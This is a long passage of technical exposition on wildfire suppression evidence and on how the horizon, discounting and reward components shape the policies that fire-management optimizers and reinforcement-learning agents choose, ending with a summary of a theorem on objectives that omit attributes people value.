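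The logic of suppression bias is nonetheless hard to dispute, because if crews stop mild fires more often than extreme ones, the remaining fires must be more extreme on average. The century-sized estimate is much less certain, since it comes from one model and nobody has yet measured the effect in the field. Crews in the simulation could only shrink fires, so it can't show that fighting one fire made another kill more trees. That claim depends on fuel buildup, for which there is field evidence.

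### What happens where fire returns

If a lack of fire makes forests burn more severely, reintroducing mild fire should reduce the risk. Wu, Sverdrup and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Low-intensity fires mitigate the risk of high-intensity wildfires in California’s forests*, using about 20 years of satellite data. They divided some 124,000 square kilometers of forest into one-kilometer squares and classified each fire's intensity by the heat that satellites recorded.

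Squares that burn mildly may already differ from those that don't, for instance by being damper or having less fuel. So for each year from 2008 to 2020, the researchers built a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of unburned squares that matched the mildly burned ones in earlier fires, weather, terrain and vegetation. They then compared what happened to the two groups afterwards.

In conifer forest, squares that had burned at low intensity were 64% less likely to burn at high intensity the following year (95% confidence interval 41% to 78%), and the protection lasted at least six years. The squares' risk of burning at all fell by only 16%. Mild fire did more to make later fires less intense than to prevent them, as the ladder-fuel explanation predicts. In hardwood forest, the risk of high-intensity fire fell by about half, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

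This is the best statistical evidence for the fuel mechanism in California, although the researchers couldn't rule out some unmeasured difference between the groups. They also studied all low-intensity fires, few of which were prescribed burns, and did not test a policy of letting fires burn, which would produce some severe fires too. High-intensity fire is also rare in any one place. Their yearly counts imply that it reached about 0.13% of California's conifer forest in an average year between 2001 and 2020, with 45% of the total area in 2020 alone. Most squares that had a mild fire would therefore not have burned at high intensity within six years anyway, and the benefit comes from the few that would have.

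Two basins in California's Sierra Nevada come closer to a test of policy. Managers have let many lightning fires burn in Sugarloaf Creek Basin since the late 1960s and in Illilouette Creek Basin, in Yosemite, since 1972. Boisramé, Thompson and colleagues (2016), in *Managed Wildfire Effects on Forest Resilience and Water in the Sierra Nevada*, found that only 20 acres of Illilouette were known to have burned between 1880 and 1973. Under the new policy, fires returned there about every 6.8 years, close to the historical interval of 6.2 years.

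Stephens, Thompson and colleagues (2021) report in *Fire, water, and biodiversity in the Sierra Nevada* that 14% of the land burned since then in Illilouette, and 16% in Sugarloaf, burned at high severity. Elsewhere in the Sierra Nevada the figure was 27% between 1984 and 2018. Both basins also have far less surface fuel and fewer trees per acre than comparable places without fire. But neither basin was ever logged, both are remote, and the rest of the range includes lower, warmer and more heavily used forest. Those differences probably explain some of the gap in severity.

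Accumulated fuel does not guarantee a severe fire. When the first large managed fire burned in Illilouette in 1974, after a century of fuel accumulation, only 9% of it was severe. Conifer forest later shrank from 82% to 62% of Illilouette as shrubs and meadows replaced it, but barely changed in Sugarloaf. Stephens and colleagues suggest that Illilouette, which is wetter, may have accumulated more fuel, or that the basins differed because managers suppressed many fires in Sugarloaf in recent years.

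Parks, Guiterman and colleagues (2025), in *A fire deficit persists across diverse North American forests*, used scarred trees at 1,851 sites in the United States and Canada to calculate how often the sites burned before 1880. At that rate, the sites would have burned 4,346 times between 1984 and 2022, but maps of modern fires showed only 989 burns, or 23% of the expected number. Even in 2020, a year of record fires in the West, 6% of the sites burned, which equaled the yearly average before 1880 and was far below the 29% that burned in 1748.

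In most of the forests that Parks and colleagues studied, a century of firefighting has coincided with much less fire than before, but the fires that do occur now kill a larger share of the trees. These results rule out the argument that suppression has led to more fire in those forests. The sample leans towards forests where mild fires were common, because the evidence comes from trees that survived fires.

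### How much of the change comes from warming

Burned area in the western United States has risen rapidly since the mid-1980s. Fuel accumulation alone doesn't explain such a fast change well, because forests had already been accumulating fuel for most of a century. Warming fits the timing better. The climate scientists John Abatzoglou and Park Williams estimated in 2016 that human-caused warming had added about 10 million acres to the forest area burned in the West between 1984 and 2015, nearly doubling it. They estimated how much drier this warming had made the fuel, then used the past relationship between dryness and burned area to calculate the additional area burned.

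Suppression didn't necessarily cause the other half. Heavy fuel and dry weather make each other more dangerous, so removing either might prevent the same fire. *Extreme Weather Magnifies the Effects of Forest Structure on Wildfire*, a 2025 study of California forests, found that forest structure affected the chance of high-severity fire about as much as extreme weather did, and that structure had a larger effect in extreme weather. The study also found that high-severity fire was more likely on private timber company land, so suppression isn't the only cause of dense, flammable forest.

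Warming alone can't explain the California evidence. Wu and colleagues compared squares with similar weather histories over the same years, so a warming climate affected both groups. The Jemez record is harder to interpret because fuel and temperature both rose there. But in 1748 and again in 1801, fire scarred 68% of the Jemez sites that were recording at the time. Trees lived through those fires, so forest on that landscape could once survive very widespread fire.

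Warming probably explains more of the recent increase in burned area than fuel does. Both affect fire severity in dry forests, but no study here reliably estimates how much each contributes.

### The dispute over how severe fires used to be

The argument about fuel is based on the idea that fires in dry forests were once mostly mild, which some researchers think is too simple. *Examining Historical and Current Mixed-Severity Fire Regimes* (2014) argues that fires in many ponderosa pine and mixed-conifer forests killed most of the trees in some patches and few in others. If that is right, some of the severe fire that people now blame on suppression is normal.

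The evidence differs by region. *Historical, Observed, and Modeled Wildfire Severity in Montane Forests* (Sherriff, Platt and colleagues, 2014) reconstructed fires before 1920 at 232 sites in the mountains of Colorado's Front Range and extended the results to 1.4 million acres. Only 16% of that area had shifted from mild fires to a higher potential for crown fire, mostly at lower elevations. *Are High-Severity Fires Burning at Much Higher Rates Recently than Historically* reviewed trends as of 2015 and found that severely burned area had increased in the southern Rockies and the Southwest, but not in the northern Rockies or the Pacific Northwest. Studies of the Sierra Nevada had conflicting results. The review predates the very large western fires of 2020 and 2021, so its account of the trends is out of date.

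A newer challenge comes from *Is Wildfire Suppression in Giant Sequoia Groves a Problem* (Hanson, 2026), which examined groves that burned in California's 2021 KNP Complex fire. Hanson sorted the land into eight groups by how long it had gone without fire and found no significant correlation between that time and the share that burned severely.

With only eight groups, the test could miss a weak or moderate relationship. It also gives a group covering 160 acres the same weight as one covering 1,400. Pooling Hanson's figures by area shows that about 12% of the land that had burned within the previous 20 years burned severely, compared with 25% of the land that had gone longer without fire. These figures come from one fire, and neighboring acres aren't independent evidence, but the data don't show that fuel made no difference.

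Hanson also calculates that high-severity fire has been rarer in the groves since 1910 than before. At the 1910–2024 rate, such fire would take 680 years to burn an area equal to all the groves, compared with 232 to 473 years at the rate before 1910. The comparison shows that severe fire was part of the groves' history. But the 1910–2024 average includes the long period when the groves had almost no fire, so it is little help in judging whether the recent fires were unusually severe.

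Wion and colleagues tested whether fires as severe as today's could have burned in the Jemez Mountains before without destroying the evidence from fire-scarred trees. They repeatedly placed severely burned patches of modern size at random on a map. In any 30-year period, the simulated fires destroyed an average of 38% of the sites with scarred trees, and every arrangement destroyed at least one. The researchers concluded that fires like these had not occurred there in 500 years.

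The test could have missed some severe fires because scientists could sample only places where scarred wood survived. A severe fire in the 1600s might therefore appear only as a gap in the network of sampled sites. But the Jemez Mountains are the most densely sampled landscape in North America, and a gap tens of thousands of acres wide would be hard to miss. The case that fire exclusion has led to more severe fire is therefore strong in the dry forests of the Southwest. It is weak for the upper slopes of the Front Range, and researchers still disagree about how large the change has been in parts of the Sierra Nevada.

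### Forests and shrublands where the argument fails

In high-elevation spruce and fir forests, fires were historically infrequent and killed most of the trees. Lodgepole pine is adapted to such fires, and many of its cones open in the heat and reseed the burned ground. Surface fires didn't keep these forests open, so suppression hasn't removed a check on ladder fuels. When these forests burn severely in a drought, the weather explains it better than a century of firefighting does.

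Canada's boreal forest also burns naturally in crown fires, but suppression may still raise the danger near towns. *Fire deficit increases wildfire risk for many communities* found that many boreal communities are surrounded by older, unburned forest, whereas a recent burn would have protected them for decades. This local effect can't explain a season like 2023, when about 37 million acres burned across Canada, seven times the average. Parks and colleagues also found more fire than expected in one far northern region, although they had only 35 sites there.

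In parts of the eastern United States, keeping fire out has made forests harder to burn, the opposite of its effect in dry western forests. Oak and pine woodlands there once burned often. Without fire, shade-tolerant trees moved in, and their damp shade and moist leaf litter slow fires down. The exceptions are severe droughts, such as the one in the southern Appalachians in 2016, and some pine stands where very flammable shrubs have spread.

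The argument that putting out fires makes later fires worse is wrong for much of southern California's chaparral, a dense shrubland where fires have always burned through the tops of the plants. People now start so many fires there that some shrubs burn again before they can produce enough seed to recover, and grasses that catch fire more easily take their place. *Climate change and California's terrestrial biodiversity*, a 2024 review, calls suppression "a conservation necessity" in chaparral and sage scrub. Letting fires burn there to restore a natural cycle would add to the damage.

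## How horizon and discounting decide whether late losses count

In a dry pine forest, a crew that puts out a fire saves timber at once, while the damage from the fuel left behind may come decades later. The horizon and the discount rate determine how much that later damage counts, and either can change which policy ranks highest.

### A worked example

Suppose that suppressing a fire costs $1 million now and leaves a 1-in-10 chance of a $100 million loss in year 30. Letting the fire burn costs $3 million now and removes that chance. Letting it burn therefore costs an extra $2 million now but avoids an expected loss of 0.1 × $100 million = $10 million in year 30.

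With any horizon under 30 years, the sum leaves out the later loss. Losses then total 1 for suppression and 3 for burning, so the optimizer picks suppression. With a 29-year horizon, it would pick suppression even if the loss in year 30 were 100,000.

If the horizon does include year 30, the answer depends on the discount rate. At a yearly rate $i$, the expected loss is worth

$$\frac{10}{(1+i)^{30}}$$

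in today's terms, and burning is the better choice when this exceeds 2. The two sides are equal when $(1+i)^{30} = 5$, which gives a break-even rate of $5^{1/30} - 1$, or about 5.5%.

| Yearly discount rate | Expected loss in today's terms | Total cost of suppressing | Total cost of letting it burn | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.00 | 11.00 | 3.00 | Let it burn |
| 4% | 3.08 | 4.08 | 3.00 | Let it burn |
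| 5.5% | 2.01 | 3.01 | 3.00 | About equal |
| 7% | 1.31 | 2.31 | 3.00 | Suppress |

At 4%, the manager spends 2 extra to save 3.08. At 7%, the same 2 saves only 1.31. (With the continuous discounting that Houtman and colleagues use, the break-even rate is slightly lower, about 5.4%.)

A large enough loss can outweigh a high discount rate but not a short horizon. At 7%, burning becomes the better choice once the possible loss passes about 152. A loss of 100 justifies burning at 4% if it comes within 41 years, but at 7% only if it comes within 23. Ladder fuels take several decades to grow, so two rates that economists might call reasonable can lead to opposite policies.

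An optimizer with a short horizon can still reach the right answer if its objective puts a value on the forest left at the end. Suppose the example stops after 20 years and the discount rate is 4%. The expected loss of 10 is still ten years away at that point, so its discounted value is 6.76. If the objective subtracts 6.76 for the suppressed forest in the final year, the present value of that penalty is 3.08, as before. Calculating the 6.76 requires a forecast of what happens after the horizon.

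The example also takes the 1-in-10 chance as known, whereas a real optimizer has to estimate it.

### Discount factors close to one

A yearly rate $i$ corresponds to a discount factor of $\gamma = 1/(1+i)$, so the break-even rate of 5.5% is a discount factor of about 0.948. Suppression is the better choice below that value, and burning is better for every $\gamma$ between that value and 1.

The statistician David Blackwell showed in 1962 that something similar holds for every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. Each has at least one policy that is best for every discount factor between some threshold below 1 and 1 itself. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) calls such a policy *Blackwell optimal*.

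The proof rests on counting crossings. With finitely many states and actions, there are only finitely many fixed rules for choosing an action in each state. The value of following one of these rules forever is

$$V_\pi(\gamma) = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} r_\pi$$

where $P_\pi$ is the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the rule, $r_\pi$ lists the expected rewards, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Written out, each entry of $V_\pi$ is one polynomial in $\gamma$ divided by another. Two such fractions are either identical or cross a finite number of times. The rules therefore change places in the ranking only finitely often as $\gamma$ rises from 0 to 1. Past the last crossing, the ranking stays the same, and the rule at the top is Blackwell optimal.

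In the worked example, suppression has value $-1 - 10\gamma^{30}$ and burning has value $-3$. The two are equal only at $\gamma$ of about 0.948. Burning has the higher value at every discount factor above that, so it is Blackwell optimal. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) calls this kind of threshold the "Blackwell discount factor" and proves that every finite Markov decision process has one.

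The theorem guarantees that the exact discount factor stops mattering once it is close enough to 1, but it doesn't give the threshold. If the loss in the example came in year 300 instead of year 30, the threshold would rise to about 0.995, a yearly discount rate of roughly 0.5%. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the patient choice is to let fires burn. If burning cost 12 now instead of 3, suppression would have the lower total cost even without discounting, so it would be the Blackwell-optimal policy.

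Setting the discount factor extremely close to 1 to be safe creates other problems. *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (2021) points out that the threshold is generally unknown in reinforcement learning and that higher discount factors typically slow learning. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) explains that a computer with limited precision can fail to separate policies when $\gamma$ is too near 1, because the calculation comes to resemble a comparison of long-run averages. A long-run average leaves out any one-off loss, since a loss of 100 in year 30 averages to zero over an unlimited number of years. Replacing discounting with the average yearly loss could therefore mean ignoring the same fire that a 29-year horizon ignores.

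### Cost plus net value change

Forest economists have their own version of this calculation. In the 1920s, the Forest Service's economists proposed minimizing firefighting costs plus fire losses, a rule that did not count any benefits of fire. In 1982, according to Houtman and colleagues, two economists changed the rule to *least cost plus net value change*, replacing losses with a measure that includes a fire's benefits as well as its damage.

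Houtman and colleagues' formula for the value of a forest applies this rule, but they built their simulation to estimate only one part of it, the saving on later firefighting:

$$B = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} e^{-it}\left(c_t^{\text{suppress}} - c_t^{\text{burn}}\right)$$

Here $c_t^{\text{suppress}}$ is the firefighting cost in year $t$ if crews suppressed the original fire, and $c_t^{\text{burn}}$ is the cost if they let it burn.

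### What one fire saves later in Oregon

The study area covers 72,164 hectares, or about 178,000 acres, in the south of the Deschutes National Forest's Fort Rock district. Ponderosa and lodgepole pine dominate. The researchers chose it partly because it is fairly far from dense housing, so managers might let a fire burn there.

The researchers generated 500 starting fires and, for each one, 50 possible futures of 100 years, using ignition and weather records from 1985 to 2009. They ran every future twice with the same later ignitions and weather. In one run, crews suppressed the starting fire, and in the other they let it burn until the weather turned mild or the season ended on October 31. Crews fought every later fire in both runs. This produced 25,000 pairs of simulated centuries, and each century took up to 20 minutes to compute.

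The model tracked fuel on plots 30 meters across. After a plot burned, it couldn't carry fire again until its fuel had regrown, which took 20 years in dry ponderosa pine, 30 in mixed conifer, 40 in mountain hemlock and 50 in lodgepole pine.

At the Forest Service's 4% discount rate, letting the starting fire burn reduced later firefighting costs by an average of $2.47 million in 2010 dollars (95% confidence interval: $2.36 million to $2.59 million). For 91.2% of the starting fires, the average saving was clearly above zero, and the highest estimate was nearly $5.8 million.

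Letting a fire burn produced the largest savings only when the fire was large and another started on the same ground within the first years of the simulation, in severe weather. The second fire was expensive if crews had suppressed the first, because plenty of fuel remained, but it had nothing to spread through if the first had burned. There was no saving in 2,294 of the 25,000 pairs, either because the starting fire barely spread or because no later fire reached the land it had burned.

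The confidence interval is narrow because it covers only chance differences in weather and ignitions, not uncertainty about the model. The most important uncertainty is in the regrowth times. The assumed twenty years without any fire looks long for dry pine, since some dry forests in California used to burn about every five years. If fuel returns faster than the model assumes, the true saving is smaller. The researchers also left out the cost of monitoring fires that managers let burn, which they expected to be low because the area has many roads.

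The effect of the starting fire largely disappeared after about 25 years because fuel had grown back. Discounting doesn't explain this, since the reduction in burned area, which the researchers didn't discount, faded at the same time. At this site, extending the horizon from 25 to 100 years would therefore add very little to the saving. In the worked example, a 25-year horizon would miss the whole loss, which falls in year 30. The horizon needed depends on how quickly the slow variable recovers, so a length that works for ponderosa pine may be too short for a forest where fuel takes a century to build up.

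The 25-year figure also depends on what crews do afterwards. In both runs they went back to fighting every fire, so the study measures the value of a single exception to full suppression and can't show what a century of letting suitable fires burn would be worth. Repeated burning might keep fuel low and make each fire safer than the last. But an agency that fights fewer fires has a smaller firefighting bill to reduce, so the saving from each burn could shrink.

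### Why the timber estimate reversed the verdict

A saving of $2.47 million is a reason to let a fire burn only if the fire doesn't destroy more than that. Houtman and colleagues roughly estimated one kind of damage, the loss of timber. They assumed that a crown fire killed the whole stand, and that a surface fire did no harm to ponderosa pine but halved the next harvest of lodgepole. They counted the timber lost in the starting fire and subtracted the timber that fire saved from later ones.

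The average net loss was $18.08 million, about seven times the saving on firefighting. After subtracting that saving, letting the fire burn was about $15.6 million worse on average than suppressing it. Letting it burn was still the better choice for only 23 of the 500 fires (4.6%). These were mostly surface fires in ponderosa pine and smaller than the average unsuppressed fire.

The simulation behind this result had a 100-year horizon, modeled fuel regrowth and included later fires in its objective, so a long horizon alone doesn't favor burning. A lower discount rate wouldn't have justified burning either. At 4%, a dollar saved in year 25 counts for about 37 cents. Even if the entire saving had come in year 25, removing the discount would raise it only to about $6.7 million, still far below the timber loss. (A lower rate would also change the timber estimate, which is a present value too.)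 This site resembles the version of the worked example in which burning costs 12 now.

However, the timber figure is a loose upper bound, because it assumes that the agency manages the entire area for timber without restrictions and that nobody salvages burned wood. If the true loss were about 14% of the estimate, the average fire would break even. Houtman and colleagues expected a more realistic figure to favor letting a larger share of fires burn.

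Their comparison also leaves out some benefits of letting a fire burn. One is avoiding the cost of fighting the starting fire, which $B$ excludes because its sum begins in year 1. That cost is often trivial, since the researchers put it at $710 for a fire that crews stop below one acre. Habitat and forest restoration could matter more, but the study did not assign them a dollar value. The decision for most of these fires therefore depends on the value of the timber and the condition of the forest, and much less on whether the horizon is 25 years or 100.

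### How much time current firefighting agents train on

Most current reinforcement-learning systems for firefighting train on one fire at a time, and the simulation ends when that fire does. Two of the newest, both from autumn 2026, are typical. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, trained a team of four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft in the FLARE simulator. Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu (2026), in *Brittle by Design?*, trained a coordinator that assigns tactics to five seaplanes and five electric aircraft. The table compares them with JaxWildfire's air tanker and the simulated helicopter.

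| Study | Length of one episode | Discount factor per step | What the reward counts | Does vegetation regrow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Çakır and colleagues (air tanker) | One fire, with no length stated | Not stated | Burning cells at each step, plus a bonus of 10 for putting the fire out | No |
| Mathur and colleagues (helicopter) | One fire, 410 steps in the example | 0.95 | Cells extinguished, fire growth, burnt area, closeness to the fire, inaction | None described |
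| Moghaddasi (crews, bulldozers, aircraft) | One fire, at most 100 steps | 0.99 | Burning added at each step | No, fuel only falls |
| Çetinkaya and colleagues (ten aircraft) | One fire, at most 24 hours | 0.99 | Burnt area, cost, emissions, casualties, escape from the map | None described |

The effect of a discount factor of 0.99 on late losses depends on the length of each time step. Çetinkaya and colleagues use ten-minute steps, so the effective horizon of 100 steps is about 17 hours, and a loss one week away would keep about 0.004% of its weight. Matching the Forest Service's discount rate of 4% a year at that step length would require a discount factor of about 0.99999925. Learning is slow with discount factors near 1, which becomes a practical obstacle here.

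Discounting matters for the helicopter even within a single fire. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, a reward at step 410 has less than a billionth of its full weight when the agent makes its first decision. Mathur and colleagues describe their reward as combining short-term suppression with long-term containment, where "long-term" means later in the same fire.

Raising the discount factor wouldn't make any of these systems account for fuel accumulation. No second fire follows the first, so the fuel that survives can't affect the score. In JaxWildfire, water turns a burning cell into a burned one, so a cell that the tanker extinguishes ends up in the same state as one that the fire consumed. A Blackwell-optimal policy for that simulator would still put the fire out as well as it could. The simulator would need regrowth and later fires before adjusting the discount factor could change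 that.

Training on a wider variety of fires doesn't lengthen the horizon either. Çetinkaya and colleagues trained coordinators on a scenario based on the Palisades fire and on an invented fire in the Pyrenees. A coordinator trained only on the easier scenario did no better than random tactics on the harder one, while a coordinator trained on both did well on each. The added variety made the coordinator more robust, but each scenario stops within a day, whereas the actual Palisades fire lasted 31 days. In an earlier study by the same team, *Leveraging High-Fidelity Digital Models and Reinforcement Learning for Mission Engineering*, two air tankers had 16 hours to fight the fire, roughly the time it took to reach the edge of the map.

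Moghaddasi's experiments show the horizon problem on a much smaller scale. In one version, each agent's reward was the burning that its action prevented in that step. Moghaddasi measured this by replaying the step without the action. An agent that cleared a strip of ground ahead of the fire received no reward for the spread that the strip blocked later. In an example fire, the ground crews trained this way favored spraying water on the flames in front of them.

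Agents trained on the near-sighted reward did better over the whole fire than agents that shared a reward for the team's result. Their final burn score, which measures how long cells burned, averaged over the map, was 20.9%, compared with 26.6% for the agents with the shared reward. The shared reward included the later effects of every action, but an agent couldn't tell from it which effects were its own. A near-sighted reward can therefore produce better long-run results than a far-sighted one when the far-sighted one is hard to learn from. Moghaddasi warns that the results shouldn't guide real firefighting.

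Some systems cover more than one fire but not the years between fires. *Predictive and Prescriptive AI toward Optimizing Wildfire Suppression* (Boussioux, Jacquillat and colleagues, 2026) uses mathematical optimization to assign crews to many fires over several days. The paper reports that its plans can double the reduction in burned area compared with simple rules, such as sending crews to the largest or nearest fires. The model allows a penalty for the state in which each fire ends, much like the value of the forest left at the end of the worked example. But in the paper's application, that state consists of the fire's area and recent growth, so it omits the fuel left on the land. The paper cites the simulation by Kreider and colleagues on the unintended effects of suppression, but it measures success by area burned.

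A short horizon is harder to defend when the system manages the forest itself. *Large-Scale Wildfire Mitigation Through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an agent that decides which stands of a Portuguese eucalyptus plantation to harvest. The agent considers one stand per step, so its horizon in steps equals the number of stands, but these steps do not represent the passage of time. The reward depends on the timber volume now and one year from now, after a single fire season, so growth or fuel beyond that year has no effect on the plan.

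The Oregon policy search by McGregor and colleagues covers a century of fires and regrowth and lets the policy vary with the fuel level. Its results therefore depend mainly on which of five reward components the designers include.

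## What the reward counts and what it omits

McGregor and colleagues ran four searches for the best fire policy for an Oregon forest, using the same weather records and hundred-year horizon each time. Three searches ended with a policy that lets most fires burn, and the fourth ended with one that fights about 80% of them. Because only the reward function changed between searches, the difference comes from what each reward counts.

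### Five components and four constituencies

The researchers built their reward functions from five components:

- *Suppression expenses* are the cost of fighting a fire. They rise with its size and the number of days it burns, and are zero if nobody fights it.
- *Timber harvest* is the number of board feet that a scheduling program cuts from the landscape under existing forest rules.
- *Ecological value* is a penalty for distance from an official restoration target, which is meant to resemble the forest before Europeans arrived. The penalty grows with the square of the distance, so a forest twice as far from the target loses four times as much.
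- *Air quality* is a penalty for each day of smoke.
- *Recreation* is a second squared penalty, for distance from the forest that hikers and campers prefer, with old, widely spaced ponderosa pines.

They then combined the components into four rewards, each a rough stand-in for one group's interests.

| Constituency | What its reward counts | Best policy found | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | All five components | Let most fires burn | Probably ecology and harvest together |
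| Politics | Leaves out suppression expenses, since someone else pays them | Let most fires burn | Ecology |
| Timber | Harvest and suppression expenses | Let most fires burn | Larger harvests |
| Home owner | Air quality and recreation | Fight about 80% | Smoke, with exceptions for recreation |

The composite reward is an unweighted sum, but the units of each term still act as weights. If the designers had applied the same penalty per hour of smoke instead of per day, a full day of smoke would count 24 times as much.

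None of the five components, including the home-owner reward, counts homes destroyed or lives lost. If a fire burned down every house in the district in one day, the home-owner reward would change only by the penalty for one smoky day, plus or minus the effect of the change in vegetation. The omission probably matters little at a site like this, fairly far from dense housing, but it would matter a great deal if an agency reused the reward near a town. It is not obvious which way the omission biases the result, since counting homes would favor fighting more fires, while counting firefighters' deaths might favor fighting fewer.

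The researchers wanted forest managers, timber companies and residents to change the reward themselves, partly because doing so can reveal what it omits. But users can only reweight outcomes that the simulator records. In the companion paper on the surrogate, McGregor and colleagues checked 20 outcome variables, which cover burned area, suppression expenses, timber lost, timber cut and ecology. Only one test policy accounts for buildings, by always fighting fires on the top half of the map to imitate a landscape with houses on one side.

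A better surrogate wouldn't fill this gap. *Accelerating Wildfire Hazard Mapping Across Canada with an AI Surrogate Modelling Framework* (2026) describes a neural network that approximates a Canadian fire simulator and runs about 806 times faster. It predicts how likely each place is to burn, how intensely it would burn, and how fast the fire would spread, but it has the same limits as the simulator.

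### How the search finds a policy

Each candidate policy is a decision tree that uses up to four tests to classify a new fire: whether rain or snow will probably put it out within eight days, how much of the landscape is heavy with fuel, how intense the fire will be given how dry the fuel is, and whether the date is close to the start or end of the fire season. The researchers fixed the eight-day limit after talking to land managers. The optimizer sets the other 14 thresholds separately for each branch of the tree, with two for fuel, four for intensity and eight for the date.

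The researchers built the surrogate's table of past episodes by running the full simulator on 360 sampled policies, for one simulated century each. Those policies depended only on the fire's likely intensity and the date. At every fire, the simulator computed the results of both fighting it and letting it burn, so the table always has an entry for the action a new policy prescribes.

The search itself uses SMAC, a general-purpose algorithm for finding good settings when each test is slow and noisy. It repeats four steps:

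1. Score some settings of the 14 thresholds on the surrogate.
2. Fit a "random forest" of ten regression trees that predicts the score of any setting, along with how uncertain the prediction is.
3. Choose ten new settings to try. Five are the most promising ones among about 10,000 candidates, and five are random.
4. Score the new settings, add them to the data, and refit.

A setting is promising if its predicted score is high or very uncertain. SMAC measures this by the expected squared improvement on the best score so far:

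$$\mathbb{E}[I^2] = \sigma^2\left[(z^2+1)\,\Phi(z) + z\,\phi(z)\right], \qquad z = \frac{\mu - f_{\max}}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the predicted score, $\sigma$ is its uncertainty, $f_{\max}$ is the best known score, and $\Phi$ and $\phi$ are the standard normal cumulative distribution and density functions. Squaring the improvement makes the search more likely to try candidates with a small chance of a large improvement.

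With unlimited tests, SMAC provably finds the setting that scores highest on the surrogate under the given reward, among policies of this one form.

### Why most of the best policies let fires burn

The simulated forest starts after many years of fire suppression, with far more vegetation than the restoration target allows. Letting fires burn is a good way to reach the target, so the ecological component pushes the politics policy toward doing so. Two of the five components, ecology and recreation, score the vegetation, so they track the slow variable fairly directly. Neither the politics reward nor the composite has a suppression-style objective.

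The home-owner reward combines two conflicting aims. Reducing smoke means putting fires out quickly, but the open pine forest that hikers like needs frequent mild fires to clear the undergrowth. The best policy found therefore puts out most fires but lets some burn. A fire that starts shortly before the autumn rains is a natural candidate to leave burning, since it clears some ground and smokes for only a few days.

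A reward with a single component usually leads to one of two trivial policies, "suppress all" or "let all burn". Letting every fire burn is best when the reward counts only firefighting expenses, because it costs nothing, while a reward that counts only smoke favors putting out nearly every fire. Distinguishing between fires improves the result only when the reward includes two competing aims. Even then, the best policies kept a default of fighting or not fighting and overrode it for exceptional fires.

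The all-or-nothing result helps explain the 10 a.m. rule, because an agency that judged its crews almost entirely by how quickly they controlled fires had no reason to adopt a rule that distinguished between fires.

### Two ways to count timber

The best policy for the timber constituency is to let most fires burn, although one would expect timber companies to want every fire put out. In the study by Houtman and colleagues, which used the same national forest and simulator, timber losses favored suppression.

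Houtman and colleagues valued the timber in the trees that each fire killed, as if the agency could have cut them all. The later study counts the trees that the scheduling program cuts, and forest rules limit that number.

McGregor, Buckingham and colleagues (2017) traced the effect of that limit in *Interactive visualization for testing Markov Decision Processes*. They were testing MDPvis, a tool that charts simulated futures so that experts can look for mistakes, on an earlier version of the fire problem. They were surprised that letting every fire burn scored higher than suppressing every fire. When they looked at the futures with the largest fires, they saw that the permitted harvest depends on how fast the trees are growing. Young trees grow quickly after a large fire, so the rule allows more cutting than it does in a slow-growing forest that has had no large fires.

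Further tests complicated this explanation. After the team fixed some bugs, the harvest barely changed from one policy to another unless old trees dominated the landscape, which rarely happened. Since fighting fires cost money and saved little harvest, letting them burn still earned a higher reward. The team checked other simulators of federal land and concluded that the result matched the real trade-off there.

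A company that owned its trees and could cut them freely might want the opposite policy from one that buys timber under a federal harvest limit. A "timber" term in the reward can represent either company's interests, and the policy the optimizer selects depends on which one it represents.

### How far to trust the rankings

The check on the full simulator showed that the surrogate's scores were too high, but fifty simulated centuries per policy were generally too few to show which policy was best for a given reward. Only the home-owner policy clearly beat the alternatives, which included suppressing every fire and letting every fire burn. Random variation between centuries hid the other differences. Halving the random error would take 200 centuries per policy, or up to 1,400 hours of computing.

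The finding that three groups would prefer to let most fires burn therefore depends mainly on the surrogate. It makes sense given how the components work, and the researchers offer it as evidence that the search behaves properly. It shouldn't serve as a recommendation for the Deschutes.

The surrogate did well in its own tests, even on policies unlike the 360 that supplied its data. One test policy let every fire burn until at least 30% of the landscape was heavy with fuel, and then suppressed every fire. The forest reached that threshold within seven years, the policy suppressed every fire for the rest of the century, and the surrogate reproduced this switch. However, the researchers measured accuracy by how closely the surrogate matched the median of each outcome, and a model can get the median right while being wrong about the worst centuries.

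(That test policy is also a warning to anyone designing such a rule. It sounds cautious to fight fires when fuel is high, but fighting them keeps the fuel high.)

MDPvis also exposed errors in the earlier simulator. Fires failed to spread east or south, which nobody had noticed because rectangular harvest areas hid the odd shapes of the smaller burns. The simulator drew different random weather depending on whether crews fought a fire, so a search over policies could have favored one that happened to get good weather. People can find errors like these by comparing simulated fires with real ones, but a missing reward component is harder to spot because the simulated forest looks right.

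### When an objective leaves out something people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result about such omissions. In its model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world and wants more of each. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives an optimizer an objective that counts only $J < L$ of them.

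They prove in their first theorem that if the optimizer settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a counted attribute, and get a better score, so the state wouldn't be final.

That might do little harm if the minimum isn't so bad, but the second theorem gives the conditions under which the harm has no limit. If one omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimizing the incomplete objective eventually leaves the person at or below any given level of wellbeing, however low. This holds for every incomplete objective of this kind exactly when a technical condition called compactness is met. Roughly, compactness requires that moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

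A small example shows what the conditions do. Let $x$ be safety from fire this year and $y$ the condition of the forest, with both at zero today and the limit $x + y \le 0$. Let the person's utility be

$$U = 2 - e^{-x} - e^{-y}$$

so that each further gain is worth less and each further loss hurts more. An optimizer that counts only $x$ pushes $y$ down to its minimum and raises $x$ by the same amount. Utility starts at 0. If $y$ can fall only to −0.1, utility drops to about −0.01, which hardly matters. If $y$ can fall to −1, utility drops to −1.09, and if it can fall to −3, to −18.1.

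If utility is $x + y$, a one-unit gain in $x$ offsets each unit lost from $y$, so utility stays at zero however far the optimizer goes. Compactness doesn't hold in this case, and harm is not guaranteed.

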